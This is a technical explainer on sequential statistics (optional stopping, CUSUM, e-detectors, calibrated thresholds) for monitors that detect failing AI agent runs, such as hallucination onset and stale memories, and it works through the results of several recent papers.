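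Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, give a short proof that the probability of stopping cancels from the comparison between a healthy run and a failing one. The record so far completely determines whether the rule stops here, so given that record, the probability of stopping is 1 in both cases. They quote Edwards, Lindman and Savage's 1963 conclusion that it is appropriate "to collect data until a point has been proven or disproven".

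Frequentists reply that such an experimenter can prove almost anything. With enough looks at the data, an unadjusted significance test is certain to reject a true null hypothesis, and *Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests* puts the false rejection rate at 32% after 50 looks. Bayesians sometimes dismiss the stopping rule as a fact about the experimenter's intentions, but the blog post *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013) argues that the rule changes how often the test would mislead, which is a property of the test.

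The two sides mostly make claims about different groups of runs. The Bayesian claim concerns all runs that reach a given level of evidence, whether healthy or failing. Hendriksen and colleagues prove that the posterior stays calibrated under any stopping rule. Each record with a likelihood ratio of 20 is 20 times as probable in a failing run as in a healthy one, and the same ratio holds for all such records combined. So if 10% of runs fail and the monitor stops only at ratios of 20 or more, at least 69% of its alarms are correct, however often it checks.

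The frequentist claim concerns only healthy runs. For these, the Bayes factor does much better than a p-value. The Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio, averaged over a prior when a hypothesis allows several possibilities. If the null hypothesis is true and simple, meaning that it specifies one complete distribution, then by Ville's inequality the probability that the Bayes factor against it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An experimenter who waits for a factor of 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever seeing it.

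This protection depends on the null hypothesis being true. *Five Bayesian Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle* (Wagenmakers, Gronau and Vandekerckhove, 2019) shows that a Bayes factor comparing a positive effect with a negative one wanders randomly when there is no effect, so someone who keeps sampling can reach either conclusion. Similarly, in the flag example, a run with flags on 11% of its steps fits neither hypothesis. Its likelihood ratio has almost no drift, so with no lower boundary and no step limit, the ratio will almost certainly pass 20 eventually.

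### When the prior is a convenience

Calibration also assumes that the prior describes how often each situation really occurs. De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, argue that priors rarely do this in practice, because most analysts use default priors chosen for mathematical convenience. A common default for the size of an effect is the Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. In its standard form, it would give a new fertiliser more than a one in twenty chance of making the crop grow at least six metres taller.

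They simulated a test with this prior, sampling until the odds reached 10 to 1 or they had 25 observations. When they drew the true effects from the prior, the posterior odds were calibrated, with or without optional stopping. They then fixed the true effect at one plausible value. The odds were only slightly off with a fixed sample size, but under optional stopping, experiments that stopped early reported odds well above the true ones.

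Some default priors cause a more basic problem because they depend on the design of the experiment. One popular prior for regression changes with the number and settings of the observations, so an analyst who stops early has to choose between the prior for the planned experiment and the prior for the one actually run. The proof that the stopping rule cancels out doesn't cover such priors.

If the null hypothesis is composite, meaning that it allows several distributions, α bounds the false alarm rate only on average over the prior. For example, if healthy runs are split evenly between easy and hard tasks and the monitor averages over the two, an overall false alarm rate of 5% could mean 10% on the hard tasks and none on the easy ones. Hendriksen and colleagues prove that in some special cases, including the standard Bayesian t-test with unknown variance, the bound holds for every distribution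 the null hypothesis allows. They also describe "safe tests", in which the prior on the null hypothesis is chosen to protect against false positives.

In the forum thread *Optional stopping problems*, Wagenmakers replies that the problem comes from misspecified models, which can distort the results of any statistical method, and is small in practice. De Heide and Grünwald themselves cite a simulation study in which the Bayesian t-test with optional stopping needed far fewer observations than the ordinary t-test for the same error rates. They add that this shows good frequentist performance but doesn't make the reported odds correct.

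For agents, misspecification seems the more serious worry, because task mixes change and a monitor's model of healthy behaviour is always rough. But a deployer with past runs doesn't need a default prior, and can estimate the share of failing runs and the distribution of flag rates from a calibration set. The resulting probabilities will be about right as long as new runs resemble the old ones.

### How the failure rate changes the meaning of an alarm

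A monitor with an alpha of 5% and a power of 42% stops 5% of healthy runs and 42% of failing ones. If 10% of 1,000 runs fail, it stops 42 of the 100 failing runs and 45 of the 900 healthy ones, so just under half of the runs it stops are failing. If 50% fail, it stops 210 failing runs and 25 healthy ones.

| Per 1,000 runs | 10% of runs fail | 50% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 42 | 210 |
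| False alarms | 45 | 25 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 48% | 89% |
| Share of runs without an alarm that fail | 6% | 38% |

The monitor's error rates are identical in both columns. The odds that an alarm is correct are the prior odds of failure multiplied by power/α. Here power/α is 8.4, well below the 20 that people might associate with a 5% test. Waiting for a likelihood ratio of 20 guarantees that power/α is at least 20, so at least 69% of those alarms were correct at the same 10% failure rate.

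At a 10% failure rate, 48% of alarms are correct, so the monitor is worth using only if a correct alarm saves at least 1.07 times what a false alarm wastes. At a 50% failure rate, a correct alarm needs to save only 12% of what a false alarm wastes.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, apply this kind of calculation to simulated robots. An alarm there stops the robot and resets the scene for another attempt. The highest false alarm rate at which the monitor is still worth having is

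f* = [p/(1 − p)] × (average saving per failure)/(cost of a false alarm),

where p is the share of attempts that fail. For one robot policy, 13.7% of attempts failed. The monitor caught 88% of the failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220, so it saved just 0.079 resets per failure. A false alarm cost 1.24 resets, which gives a break-even rate of 1.0%. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues had set the monitor's threshold for a 5% false alarm rate, and on new attempts the rate was 7.25%. Using the monitor therefore cost more than never stopping.

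Even a perfect detector that recognised every failure at once would lose money if its false alarm rate exceeded about 3%. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of the eight combinations of monitor and response never raised an alarm. One monitor saved money in some tests with weakened robots, where failures were more common.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that a reset costs ten times as much as a typical successful attempt, although the monitor above still lost money when a reset cost only twice as much. Restarting a software agent is often cheaper, so its monitor could tolerate more false alarms. *BAGEN* tested a simple rule that ends a run when the model itself predicts that it can't finish. Across models, this saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. If half of all runs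 fail, even a 28% saving with a 4.2-point drop is worthwhile as long as a success is worth less than the tokens used in about three failed runs.

### Deciding how many tools an agent gets

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, use the costs of stopping early and late to train a stopping rule. Their agent can receive tools such as database lookups, and another model has already ranked these by relevance. The rule goes down the list and decides where to stop. Too few tools leave the agent unable to do the task, while extra ones add expense and expose more private data. The payoff is

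U = (1 if the agent has every tool it needs, otherwise 0) − λ × (total cost of the tools),

where λ sets how much cost matters.

Suppose λ is 0.12, each tool costs 1 and the task needs the first five tools on the list. Stopping at five gives a payoff of 0.40. Stopping at four gives −0.48, because the agent has used four tools and still can't do the task. Stopping at six gives 0.28. Stopping one tool early lowers the payoff by 0.88, about seven times the 0.12 lost by stopping one tool late.

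For past tasks with known requirements, Feng and colleagues calculate the difference between the payoff from stopping at each point on the list and the best payoff available further down. They train a simple classifier to predict which payoff is higher, weighting each training example by the size of the difference. They prove that the weights of the mistakes the classifier makes on its way down a list add up exactly to the payoff it loses.

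The more obvious approach, stopping when the agent is very likely to have enough tools already, can give the wrong answer even if the probability estimate is perfectly calibrated. If there is a 40% chance that something is missing, buying the next tool makes sense when that tool is probably the missing one, but perhaps not when the missing tool is far down the list or very expensive.

On 67 simulated retail service tasks with equal tool costs, the trained rule had an average payoff of 0.400. The approach based on estimated sufficiency scored 0.352, and giving every task the same number of tools scored 0.277. The best possible stopping points would have scored 0.513. A simple cutoff on the relevance scores reached 0.376, and its difference from the trained rule could be due to chance. The trained rule's advantage over the sufficiency estimate generally grew with the weight placed on cost.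 But on a set of telecom tasks with unequal costs, the rule's average payoff was −0.001, so giving the agent no tools would have done as well.

Feng and colleagues also ran the retail agent live. With the trained rule, the agent received an average of 4.4 of the seven lookup tools and completed 67% of tasks, compared with 58% when it had all seven, but this difference was not statistically significant. Removing one necessary tool from the correct set lowered success from 67% to 24%, which supports treating stopping early as a worse mistake than stopping late.

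The rule chooses all the tools before the agent uses any of them, so it gets no new evidence between decisions, whereas a monitor watching a run does. The training method could still work for a monitor. A developer can take recorded runs with known outcomes, calculate what stopping at each step would have saved or lost, and weight the monitor's training examples accordingly.

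## Detecting a run that goes wrong partway

Wald's test is slow to detect when a run that started well goes wrong, and the delay grows with the length of the healthy period. In the flag example, 200 healthy steps push the log likelihood ratio down to about −19. The test then raises an alarm at the safe boundary, a likelihood ratio of 20, about 156 steps after the change, compared with 48 steps when the healthy period lasts 40.

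Change detection is the part of sequential analysis that deals with runs that go wrong partway. It grew out of factory quality control, where a process runs normally for an unknown time before something shifts.

### Page's cumulative sum

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, uses the same log ratio as Wald's test but never lets it fall below zero:

S₀ = 0 and S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ln[f₁(X_t)/f₀(X_t)]).

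The monitor raises an alarm when S_t first reaches a threshold h. Because S_t is reset to zero whenever it would go negative, 200 good steps at the start of a run leave it no lower than one good step would.

*Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives an equivalent form of the rule. At each step, the monitor calculates the log ratio from every possible starting step up to the present and uses the largest, so the rule works even when the step at which the run went wrong is unknown.

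In the flag example, about eight clean steps cancel one flag, so a simple counter gives almost the same result. The counter adds 8 points for a flag, subtracts 1 for a clean step and never goes below zero. If the alarm is set at 24 points, three flags in a row trigger it at any stage of the run.

### Average run length and worst-case delay

A CUSUM will give a false alarm on any healthy run that lasts long enough. Statisticians therefore usually control its average run length, which is the mean number of steps before a false alarm on a run that stays healthy.

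The detection delay depends on when the change occurs and on the record before it. Gary Lorden's worst-case measure, from 1971, finds the average delay after the least favourable preceding record for each possible time of the change, then takes the largest of these averages. For CUSUM, the least favourable record is one that leaves the sum at zero.

Lorden proved that CUSUM has almost the shortest possible worst-case delay when the average run length is very long. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, describes his proof, which builds a change detector from one-sided sequential tests. A new test starts at every step, and the detector stops when any test rejects. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that, for any required average run length, no detector has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. Both results assume independent observations with known distributions before and after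 the change.

Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2011), in *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection*, consider Lorden's measure too pessimistic. They prefer Moshe Pollak's, which averages over all records that had no alarm before the change. CUSUM isn't exactly optimal by that measure, but *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) notes that it is nearly optimal when false alarms are rare.

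Two approximations are enough for rough planning:

- average run length ≈ e^h
- worst-case delay ≈ h/I.

The information per step, I, is the average rise in the log ratio at each step of a failing run. In the flag example, it is 0.14. For an average run length of 1,000 steps, the threshold h is 6.9 and the detection delay is about 49 steps.

### Average run length and the error rate of a run

An average run length of 1,000 may sound safe for runs of 1,000 steps, but it isn't. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky report that, for independent observations, the time to a false alarm has roughly an exponential distribution. A healthy run of N steps then has a false alarm with probability

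1 − e^(−N/ARL),

where ARL is the average run length. If the two are equal, this is 63%. To hold it to 5% over 1,000 steps, the average run length must be about 19,500. Because the delay depends on the logarithm of the average run length, this twentyfold increase adds only about 21 steps.

| Average run length | False alarm rate in 1,000 steps | Delay by the approximation | Exact delay |
|---|---|---|---|
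| 1,000 | 63% | 49 steps | 27 steps |
| 19,500 | 5% | 71 steps | 48 steps |

The last column comes from an exact calculation for the points counter, with alarms at 24 and 41 points. The approximation overstates the delay because e^h underestimates the average run length. In the flag example, the true average is about 18 times e^h, so a much lower threshold is enough.

When a run fails from the start, the one-sided test with a boundary of 20 detects the failure in about 26 steps, while a CUSUM that limits false alarms to 5% over 1,000 steps takes 48. CUSUM is faster only if the run works properly for at least the first 33 steps or so.

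When observations are dependent, the average run length can be a poor guide to the error rate. For example, a detector that stops half of all healthy runs at step 1 and the rest at step 1,999 has an average run length of 1,000. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky instead suggest controlling the probability of a false alarm within any window of a given length, which is generally a stricter requirement. Observations from language models are normally dependent, and Xie suggests defining the change as a shift in how each new score depends on the earlier ones.

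### E-detectors

An e-process tests whether a run has been healthy since one particular step. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, extend the idea to a change at an unknown time. An e-detector is a non-negative process M whose expected value at any stopping time τ is at most the expected number of steps so far when the run is healthy:

E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ].

To build one, imagine that a new gambler arrives before every step with 1 unit of money and bets from then on that the run is failing. M is the total wealth of all the gamblers. In a healthy run none of them gains on average, so their total wealth averages no more than the number of units they brought. The monitor can update it with

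M_t = L_t × (M_{t−1} + 1),

where L_t is the betting factor for the step, 4 for a flag and 0.84 for a clean step in the example. Statisticians call this total the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic. The wealth of the richest gambler alone gives CUSUM, without the logarithm.

Sounding the alarm when M ≥ A guarantees an average run length of at least A, because the average of M at the alarm can't exceed the average number of steps taken. The same threshold works for the total and for the richest gambler's wealth. Since the total is always at least as large, Shin and colleagues recommend using it when the deployer can't calculate a tighter threshold for CUSUM.

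As with an e-process, the guarantee requires only that each bet be fair or unfavourable given everything so far. It doesn't require independent steps or a complete model of healthy behaviour. Shin and colleagues demonstrated this on the scores of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They assumed only that no game had a margin above 80 points and that the team's average margin was −1 or worse before the change. With A set to 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons, the detector found the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

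E-detectors also limit early false alarms. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proves that the probability of a false alarm by step t is at most t/A. A deployer whose runs end by step 1,000 can set A to 20,000 to keep the probability of a false alarm at or below 5%. This is almost the same figure as in the table, but it doesn't rely on the exponential approximation.

For runs with no maximum length, *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) gives later gamblers less starting money. The gambler who arrives at step s receives an amount proportional to 1/[s(1 + ln s)²], and the amounts sum to at most 1 unit. The gamblers' total wealth is then an e-process, so raising an alarm when it reaches 20 keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below 5%, however long the run lasts.

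The relevant gambler starts with less money the later the change happens. If the run in the flag example goes wrong after 200 steps, that gambler has about 1/13,500 of a unit and needs about 90 steps to reach 20, by the same approximation that gave 71 steps for CUSUM. If the run goes wrong after 2,000 steps, the gambler needs about 110, while a test that accumulates evidence from step one would need more than 1,300. The gambler's delay has no upper limit, but it grows only with the logarithm of the time of the change.

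### Repeated alarms after restarts

An alarm may call a person instead of ending the run. If that person finds nothing wrong, the agent continues and the monitor restarts from zero. The deployer then wants to know how many false alarms to expect.

Ramdas sets a permitted rate of λ false alarms per step. The expected number of false alarms up to any stopping time must be at most λ times the expected number of steps. This condition holds if the chance of a false alarm at each step, given the whole record so far, never exceeds λ. The number of false alarms divided by λ is then itself an e-detector, which gives two limits:

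- the j-th false alarm comes, on average, no earlier than step j/λ
- the probability of at least j false alarms by step t is at most λt/j.

At a false-alarm rate of one per 1,000 steps, the fifth false alarm comes at step 5,000 or later on average, and the chance of five within the first 1,000 steps is at most 20%.

Polunchenko and Tartakovsky report that, assuming independent observations, the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic has the shortest average delay for a given average run length when many false alarms and restarts are likely before the real change. These results don't cover the risk that the person wrongly clears a run that is already failing. The monitor then has to collect its evidence again, which takes another 48 steps in the flag example.

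Suppose an operator monitors many agents and stops at the first alarm. If nothing is wrong with any run, every reported change is false, so the usual limit on the share of false reports is impossible to meet. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) proposes measuring errors relative to the expected monitoring time, which it calls "error over patience".

### Scores that drift the wrong way

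CUSUM needs an assumption about how a failing run behaves, and a bad assumption can make it extremely slow to detect the failure. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in agents that store and reuse solutions. A stored solution becomes stale when the facts behind it change. Many systems score each solution, adding a point when it works and subtracting a point when it fails, and delete it when its score gets too low.

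If the score has a maximum, such a counter is equivalent to a CUSUM. The score's distance below its maximum rises by 1 for a failure, falls by 1 for a success and can't go below zero. When a healthy memory fails 5% of the time, this is exactly the CUSUM for detecting a change to a failure rate of 95%. If the rate actually changes to 25%, successes still outnumber failures by three to one, so the distance keeps drifting towards zero and only an unlikely streak of failures triggers an alarm.

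Zhou, Rong and colleagues prove that the delay depends on the average drift after the change. If A is the mean number of uses before a false alarm, the delay grows in proportion to

- ln A if the sum drifts upwards
- (ln A)² if it has no drift
- a power of A if it drifts downwards.

For the change from 5% to 25%, the power is 0.373. The likelihood ratio gives a failure about seven times the weight of a success. With those weights, the exact delay is 41 uses when A is about 160,000 and 54 when A is about 3 million. The equal-weight counter takes 5.7 and 13 times as long. (The approximation ln A/I would give 53 and 66 uses for the better rule, so it is too pessimistic here as well.)

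A counter with no maximum has the same problem as a test that accumulates evidence from step one, because new failures have to offset a memory's past successes before it can be deleted. At a failure rate of 25%, the paper puts the probability that a stale memory is never deleted at 50% or more for a rule modelled on the agent-memory system ACE, and at 89% or more for one modelled on ExpeL.

The flag example has the same weakness. If failing runs have flags on only 10% of their steps, a CUSUM designed for 20% falls by an average of 0.016 per step. With the alarm set at 41 points, it takes about 375 steps to raise the alarm instead of 48. Part of this delay is unavoidable because a smaller change provides less evidence under any rule. When a deployer knows only a range for the failing rate, Zhou, Rong and colleagues recommend designing for the lowest rate in that range.

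They also ran the rules on recorded answers from five open models, using questions about a knowledge base whose facts changed. Of 156 stale memories, the two counters left 50% and 47% in use at the end, compared with 2% for a CUSUM with likelihood-ratio weights. But these counters had no maximum, and most of the stale memories failed at least 75% of the time, so this result is weak evidence about small changes. On 217 memories that were only partly stale, the equal-weight CUSUM took 1.2 to 1.5 times as many uses as the best weighting, a much smaller penalty than in the worked example.

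### Detecting a hallucination as it begins

The formulas also assume that the monitor can calculate a likelihood ratio, but in practice it usually has to use a substitute. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) runs CUSUM on measures of how surprising an agent's behaviour is, and *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) combines uncertainty with signs of repetition. The second paper calls its method "CUSUM-shaped" because the threshold is set empirically and provides no false alarm guarantee.

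In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) measured how much using a substitute score can worsen detection. The task was to detect when a language model starts to make something up, using 33 measurements for each token (a word or part of a word). The test set had 2,700 generated texts, of which 943 contained a hallucination.

Itkin first estimated the shortest possible delay in detecting a hallucination. If the measurements are normally distributed, each hallucinated token provides about 3.5 nats of information. A detector that averages 100 tokens before a false alarm would then have a minimum delay of (ln 100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. Itkin then trained several detectors and compared them at that false-alarm rate.

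| Detector | Average delay when it caught the hallucination | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score for each token | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear score for each token | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network, alarm on its score | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

A recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier tokens, was the fastest detector when combined with CUSUM, but it caught the fewest hallucinations. The average delays exclude missed hallucinations. When Itkin counted each miss as the longest delay possible in that text, the averages rose to between 56 and 66 tokens.

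Most of the gain in speed came from the nonlinear score, which accounted for 12.9 of the 19.3 tokens between the slowest and fastest detectors in the table. Adding up evidence with CUSUM accounted for another 4.5, and the remaining 1.9 could be due to chance. A standard CUSUM that used the bell-curve model directly took about 41 tokens, longer than the linear score took without accumulation.

Itkin proves that a CUSUM gains less information per step, and is proportionally slower, if its score is anything other than the log likelihood ratio or a shifted and rescaled version of it. The network's score gained only 0.78 of the possible 3.5 units per step, which accounts for a factor of 4.5 in the detection delay. Rescaling the score can't change this, and in the experiments neither more measurements nor a different training objective helped.

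The false alarm setting was also very loose. The texts averaged about 120 tokens, so with an average run length of 100, about 70% of clean texts would have a false alarm if the alarms were evenly spread. Itkin calculates that limiting false alarms to 1% per text would require a per-token rate about 100 times lower. CUSUM theory also assumes that a change is permanent, but the hallucinated passages lasted only 11 tokens on average, so even the fastest detector would often respond only after the passage had ended.

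### Thresholds that failed on other models

A change detector also needs a baseline for healthy behaviour. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B on 30 conversations each. In each 100-turn conversation, the model had to keep track of something, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses, and every turn had an exact answer.

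When the models worked from the full conversation history, their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. This also happened in the intended healthy baseline, conversations whose questions never got harder. In most configurations, no accuracy threshold could keep false alarms to 5%, because the decline began before the monitor had recorded any normal behaviour.

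The other available signals were misleading. In GPT-4o-mini's conversations, the similarity between repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98 while accuracy fell from 61% to 8%. A model with the wrong stock figure can reason from it consistently, so a monitor for erratic behaviour would miss the failure.

In a second set of conversations, the models received a correct summary of the current state at each turn. This prevented the early collapse and left only the planned increases in difficulty for the monitors to detect. Şenol developed detection rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to the other two models.

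| Rule developed on GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3 70B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on accuracy: changes detected within 33 turns | 6 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Threshold on coherence: alarms in conversations with a change | 11 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Threshold on coherence: alarms in conversations without one | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |

The CUSUM monitor performed poorly partly because of its design. It averaged accuracy over 20 turns and ignored the first 20 averages, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. A later version without this restriction detected 14 of 18 changes for Llama and 15 of 18 for Gemma. But its threshold caused 3 false alarms in 12 unchanged Llama conversations, after causing none in 12 for GPT-4o-mini.

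One conversation also contains little evidence. In Şenol's simulations, a test with a 5% false alarm rate could detect 80% of changes within 33 turns only if accuracy fell by about 50 percentage points. The actual falls were 10 to 30 points. Combining six conversations at each turn reduced the detectable fall to 20 points, and combining 18 reduced it to 10. Combining conversations could show that a deployed system has become worse, but not which run to stop.

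These were small or older models, and the early collapse may be less common in current ones. Şenol could not include the newer Gemma 4 31B because even the hardest questions were too easy for it. The problem of transferring thresholds also appeared in the conversations with correct summaries, so it doesn't depend on the collapse. A deployer who changes the underlying model would need a new calibration set before relying on the old threshold.

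## Experiments with step-by-step verifier scores

Şenol's alarm thresholds worked poorly on models they weren't developed for. A deployer can avoid this by setting the threshold from past runs of the agent being monitored. *E-valuator* (ICML 2026) does this, and also uses those runs to learn how much evidence each verifier score provides. Its experiments replay recorded runs whose outcomes are known. A verifier scores every step, and the researchers work out where a monitor would have stopped the run.

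### From verifier scores to a likelihood ratio

Many verifiers report the probability that a run will succeed. Stopping a run when this probability falls below α doesn't control the false alarm rate, even if the probabilities are perfectly accurate. *E-valuator* gives an extreme example, in which a verifier correctly assigns a 0.5% chance of success to 99% of runs and a 50% chance to the other 1%. Out of 100,000 runs, 495 in the large group and 500 in the small one would succeed. Stopping every run with less than a 1% chance would therefore stop about half of the runs that would have succeeded.

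*E-valuator* uses the scores to estimate a likelihood ratio instead. The deployer first collects past runs of the agent, with a verifier score for each step, and labels each run as a success or a failure. Individual steps don't need labels. The method then randomly splits the runs into two halves. It uses one half to train a separate classifier for each step t, which takes all the scores up to that step and estimates f_t, the probability that the run will succeed. It uses the other half to set the threshold.

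Bayes' rule turns the classifier's estimate into a likelihood ratio:

M_t = [(1 − f_t)/f_t] × [π/(1 − π)],

where π is the share of all runs that succeed. Suppose 60% of runs succeed, but after three low scores the classifier gives this one a 20% chance. The ratio is then (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4), or 6, so a record like this is six times as probable in a failing run as in a successful one.

Because the classifier's input is the whole sequence of scores, it can learn to give little weight to repeated low scores from a single fault. A run's length also counts as evidence in the formula, because the classifier for step t is trained only on runs that lasted at least t steps, while π describes all runs. If half of all runs succeed but only 20% of those that reach step 20 do, the ratio at step 20 is about 4 before the scores have any effect.

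The estimate is harder for long runs. At step 200, the classifier has 200 scores as inputs, and perhaps only a few dozen past runs lasted that long. *E-valuator* reuses the last classifier it could train once the training half no longer contains both successes and failures.

### One number per run

To set the threshold, the method records the highest ratio reached by each successful run in the second half. A monitor with threshold c gives a false alarm on a successful run if the ratio reaches c at any step, so only the run's highest ratio matters, however many checks the run contains. A threshold that 95% of these highest ratios stay below therefore gives false alarms on about 5% of successful runs.

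The exact guarantee follows from ranking the maxima. Suppose the deployer has 99 successful runs and sets the threshold at the fifth-highest maximum. If a new successful run comes from the same source, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of being in the top five and exceeding the threshold. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses the same argument for robots and notes that the false alarm rate falls short of its limit by less than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration successes.

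The rank argument requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) points out that the steps within a run don't have to be exchangeable. Bursts of low scores are not a problem if they occur equally often in the calibration runs, because the recorded maxima already include their effect.

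A deployer could instead calibrate each check separately and divide alpha among them. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), a study of image generators, proves that both this approach and calibrating on the maximum keep the false alarm rate within its limit. But dividing alpha takes far more data. For 100 checks and α = 5%, each check is allowed a false alarm rate of 0.05%, and confirming such a low rate by ranks takes at least 1,999 successful runs, compared with 19 when calibrating on the maximum.

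The maximum has its own weakness, since one high score anywhere in a successful run raises the threshold at every step. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls this approach simple but conservative. If successful runs usually have a difficult tenth step, a constant threshold has to allow for high scores there, even when a much lower score at step 3 would already be alarming. Some robot monitors therefore use a threshold that follows the average score of successful runs over time.

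### How many successful runs the threshold needs

The 5% in the rank argument is an average over all the calibration sets a deployer might have collected. A particular set may give a threshold that is too low. *E-valuator* therefore offers a stronger guarantee: with probability at least 1 − δ, the calibration set gives a threshold whose false alarm rate is at most α′. To achieve this, it sets the threshold at the k-th lowest maximum, using the smallest k for which

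P(Binomial(n, 1 − α′) ≥ k) ≤ δ.

By default, the *E-valuator* software gives 90% of alpha to α′ and 10% to δ. For α = 5%, α′ is 0.045 and δ is 0.005. Even the highest maximum is a safe threshold only if (1 − α′)ⁿ ≤ δ, so the number of successful runs must be at least

n = ln 0.005/ln 0.955 = 115.1,

or 116. With fewer, the software sets the threshold to infinity and the monitor never raises an alarm.

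| Successful runs used for the threshold | Average false alarm rate, rank rule at 5% | Average false alarm rate, *E-valuator* defaults at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5.0% | 0% (no alarms) |
| 116 | 4.3% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 5.0% | about 2.9% |

With 116 runs, the stronger guarantee requires setting the threshold to the highest value seen in any run. As a result, the monitor uses less than a fifth of its allowance and misses failing runs that a lower threshold would catch.

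The 116 runs must also be successful ones from the half of the labelled runs kept for setting the threshold, so an agent that succeeds 58% of the time needs about 400 labelled runs in total. *E-valuator* reports that a couple of hundred calibration runs are enough to control the false alarm rate. With 200 runs of this agent, at α = 5% and the software's default settings, the rate would be controlled only because the monitor would never stop a run.

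### Results on six sets of questions

The researchers tested *E-valuator* on six datasets, which covered mathematics problems (GSM8k, MATH and AIME), medical exam questions (MedQA), questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA) and a broad multiple-choice exam (MMLU-Pro). The agents were Aviary and OctoTools, which used tools, and Claude Sonnet 4, which reasoned in steps. The verifier was either Claude Haiku 3.5, which estimated the chance of success after each tool call, or a model trained to judge reasoning steps. For each dataset, the researchers averaged the results over 50 random splits, with 20% of the runs for calibration and 80% for testing.

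The verifiers were weak, with an average AUC ranging from 0.59 on MMLU-Pro to 0.70 on MedQA. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would give 0.5.

On HotpotQA, with α, the limit on the share of successful runs stopped, set at 40%, *E-valuator* caught 78% of failing runs and stopped 31% of successful ones. Stopping whenever the raw score fell below α caught 84% of failing runs but stopped 60% of successful ones, well over the limit. If half of all runs fail, about 72% of *E-valuator*'s alarms are correct, compared with 58% for the raw scores. This is a clear improvement, but few deployers would accept a monitor that ends almost a third of their successful runs.

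The researchers also measured how much computation the method could save. On MATH, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 58% of the problems when no runs were stopped early. With the monitor, it solved 50% and used 81% of the tokens. Using the raw scores to decide when to stop took more than 95% of the tokens to reach the same accuracy, because this ended failing runs late.

If the agent skipped 19% of the problems at random, it would also use about 81% of the tokens and would solve about 47% of all problems. The monitor therefore improves accuracy over random skipping by about three percentage points. The raw scores do worse than random skipping, which would reach 50% accuracy with about 86% of the tokens.

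These runs were also very short, averaging 2.4 steps on MedQA and 4.7 on HotpotQA. On MATH, many of the alarms came after the first step. Repeated checking is therefore a mild problem in these experiments, and they provide little evidence about agents that work for hundreds of steps.

### Why a threshold of 1/α can fail

A second version of *E-valuator* stops a run when the likelihood ratio reaches 1/α, without calibrating the threshold. If the ratio is exact, Ville's inequality limits the false alarm rate to α for runs of any length. But the classifier estimates the ratio, and the estimate isn't guaranteed to average 1 in successful runs, so the limit may not hold.

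If the estimate can be up to twice the true ratio, an estimate of 20 may mean a true ratio of only 10. Under Ville's inequality, the true ratio can reach 10 in up to 10% of successful runs, compared with 5% for a ratio of 20. The deployer can't detect this error from the monitor's output alone.

The threshold based on maxima doesn't have this problem. The maxima come from the same estimated ratios that the monitor will use, so any consistent error affects both equally. The false alarm guarantee holds for any score, even an uninformative one, and no longer depends on e-processes. A better estimate of the likelihood ratio improves the power.

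On short runs, the 1/α version usually stops far fewer successful runs than α allows. With α at 50%, it stopped only 4.5% of successful runs on MedQA and 21% on HotpotQA, according to the first version of the paper. On HotpotQA, it caught 62% of failing runs, while the version calibrated on maxima caught 81% but stopped 48% of successful ones.

The margin shrinks as runs get longer. The first version of the paper also tested the method on online chess games, many over 50 moves long, with the chess program Stockfish as the verifier. In these games, the 1/α version exceeded its limit when α was low, which the researchers attribute to errors in the estimated ratios for long games. *E-valuator* suggests the 1/α version for agents that may run indefinitely, but the chess result shows that the estimates are least reliable on long runs.

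A related method fails for the same reason. At the end of a run, it multiplies the threshold by a random number between 0 and 1. This raises the power and keeps the test valid if the likelihood ratio is exact, but with estimated ratios the method exceeded its limit on MMLU-Pro and AIME.

### A single threshold on the raw score

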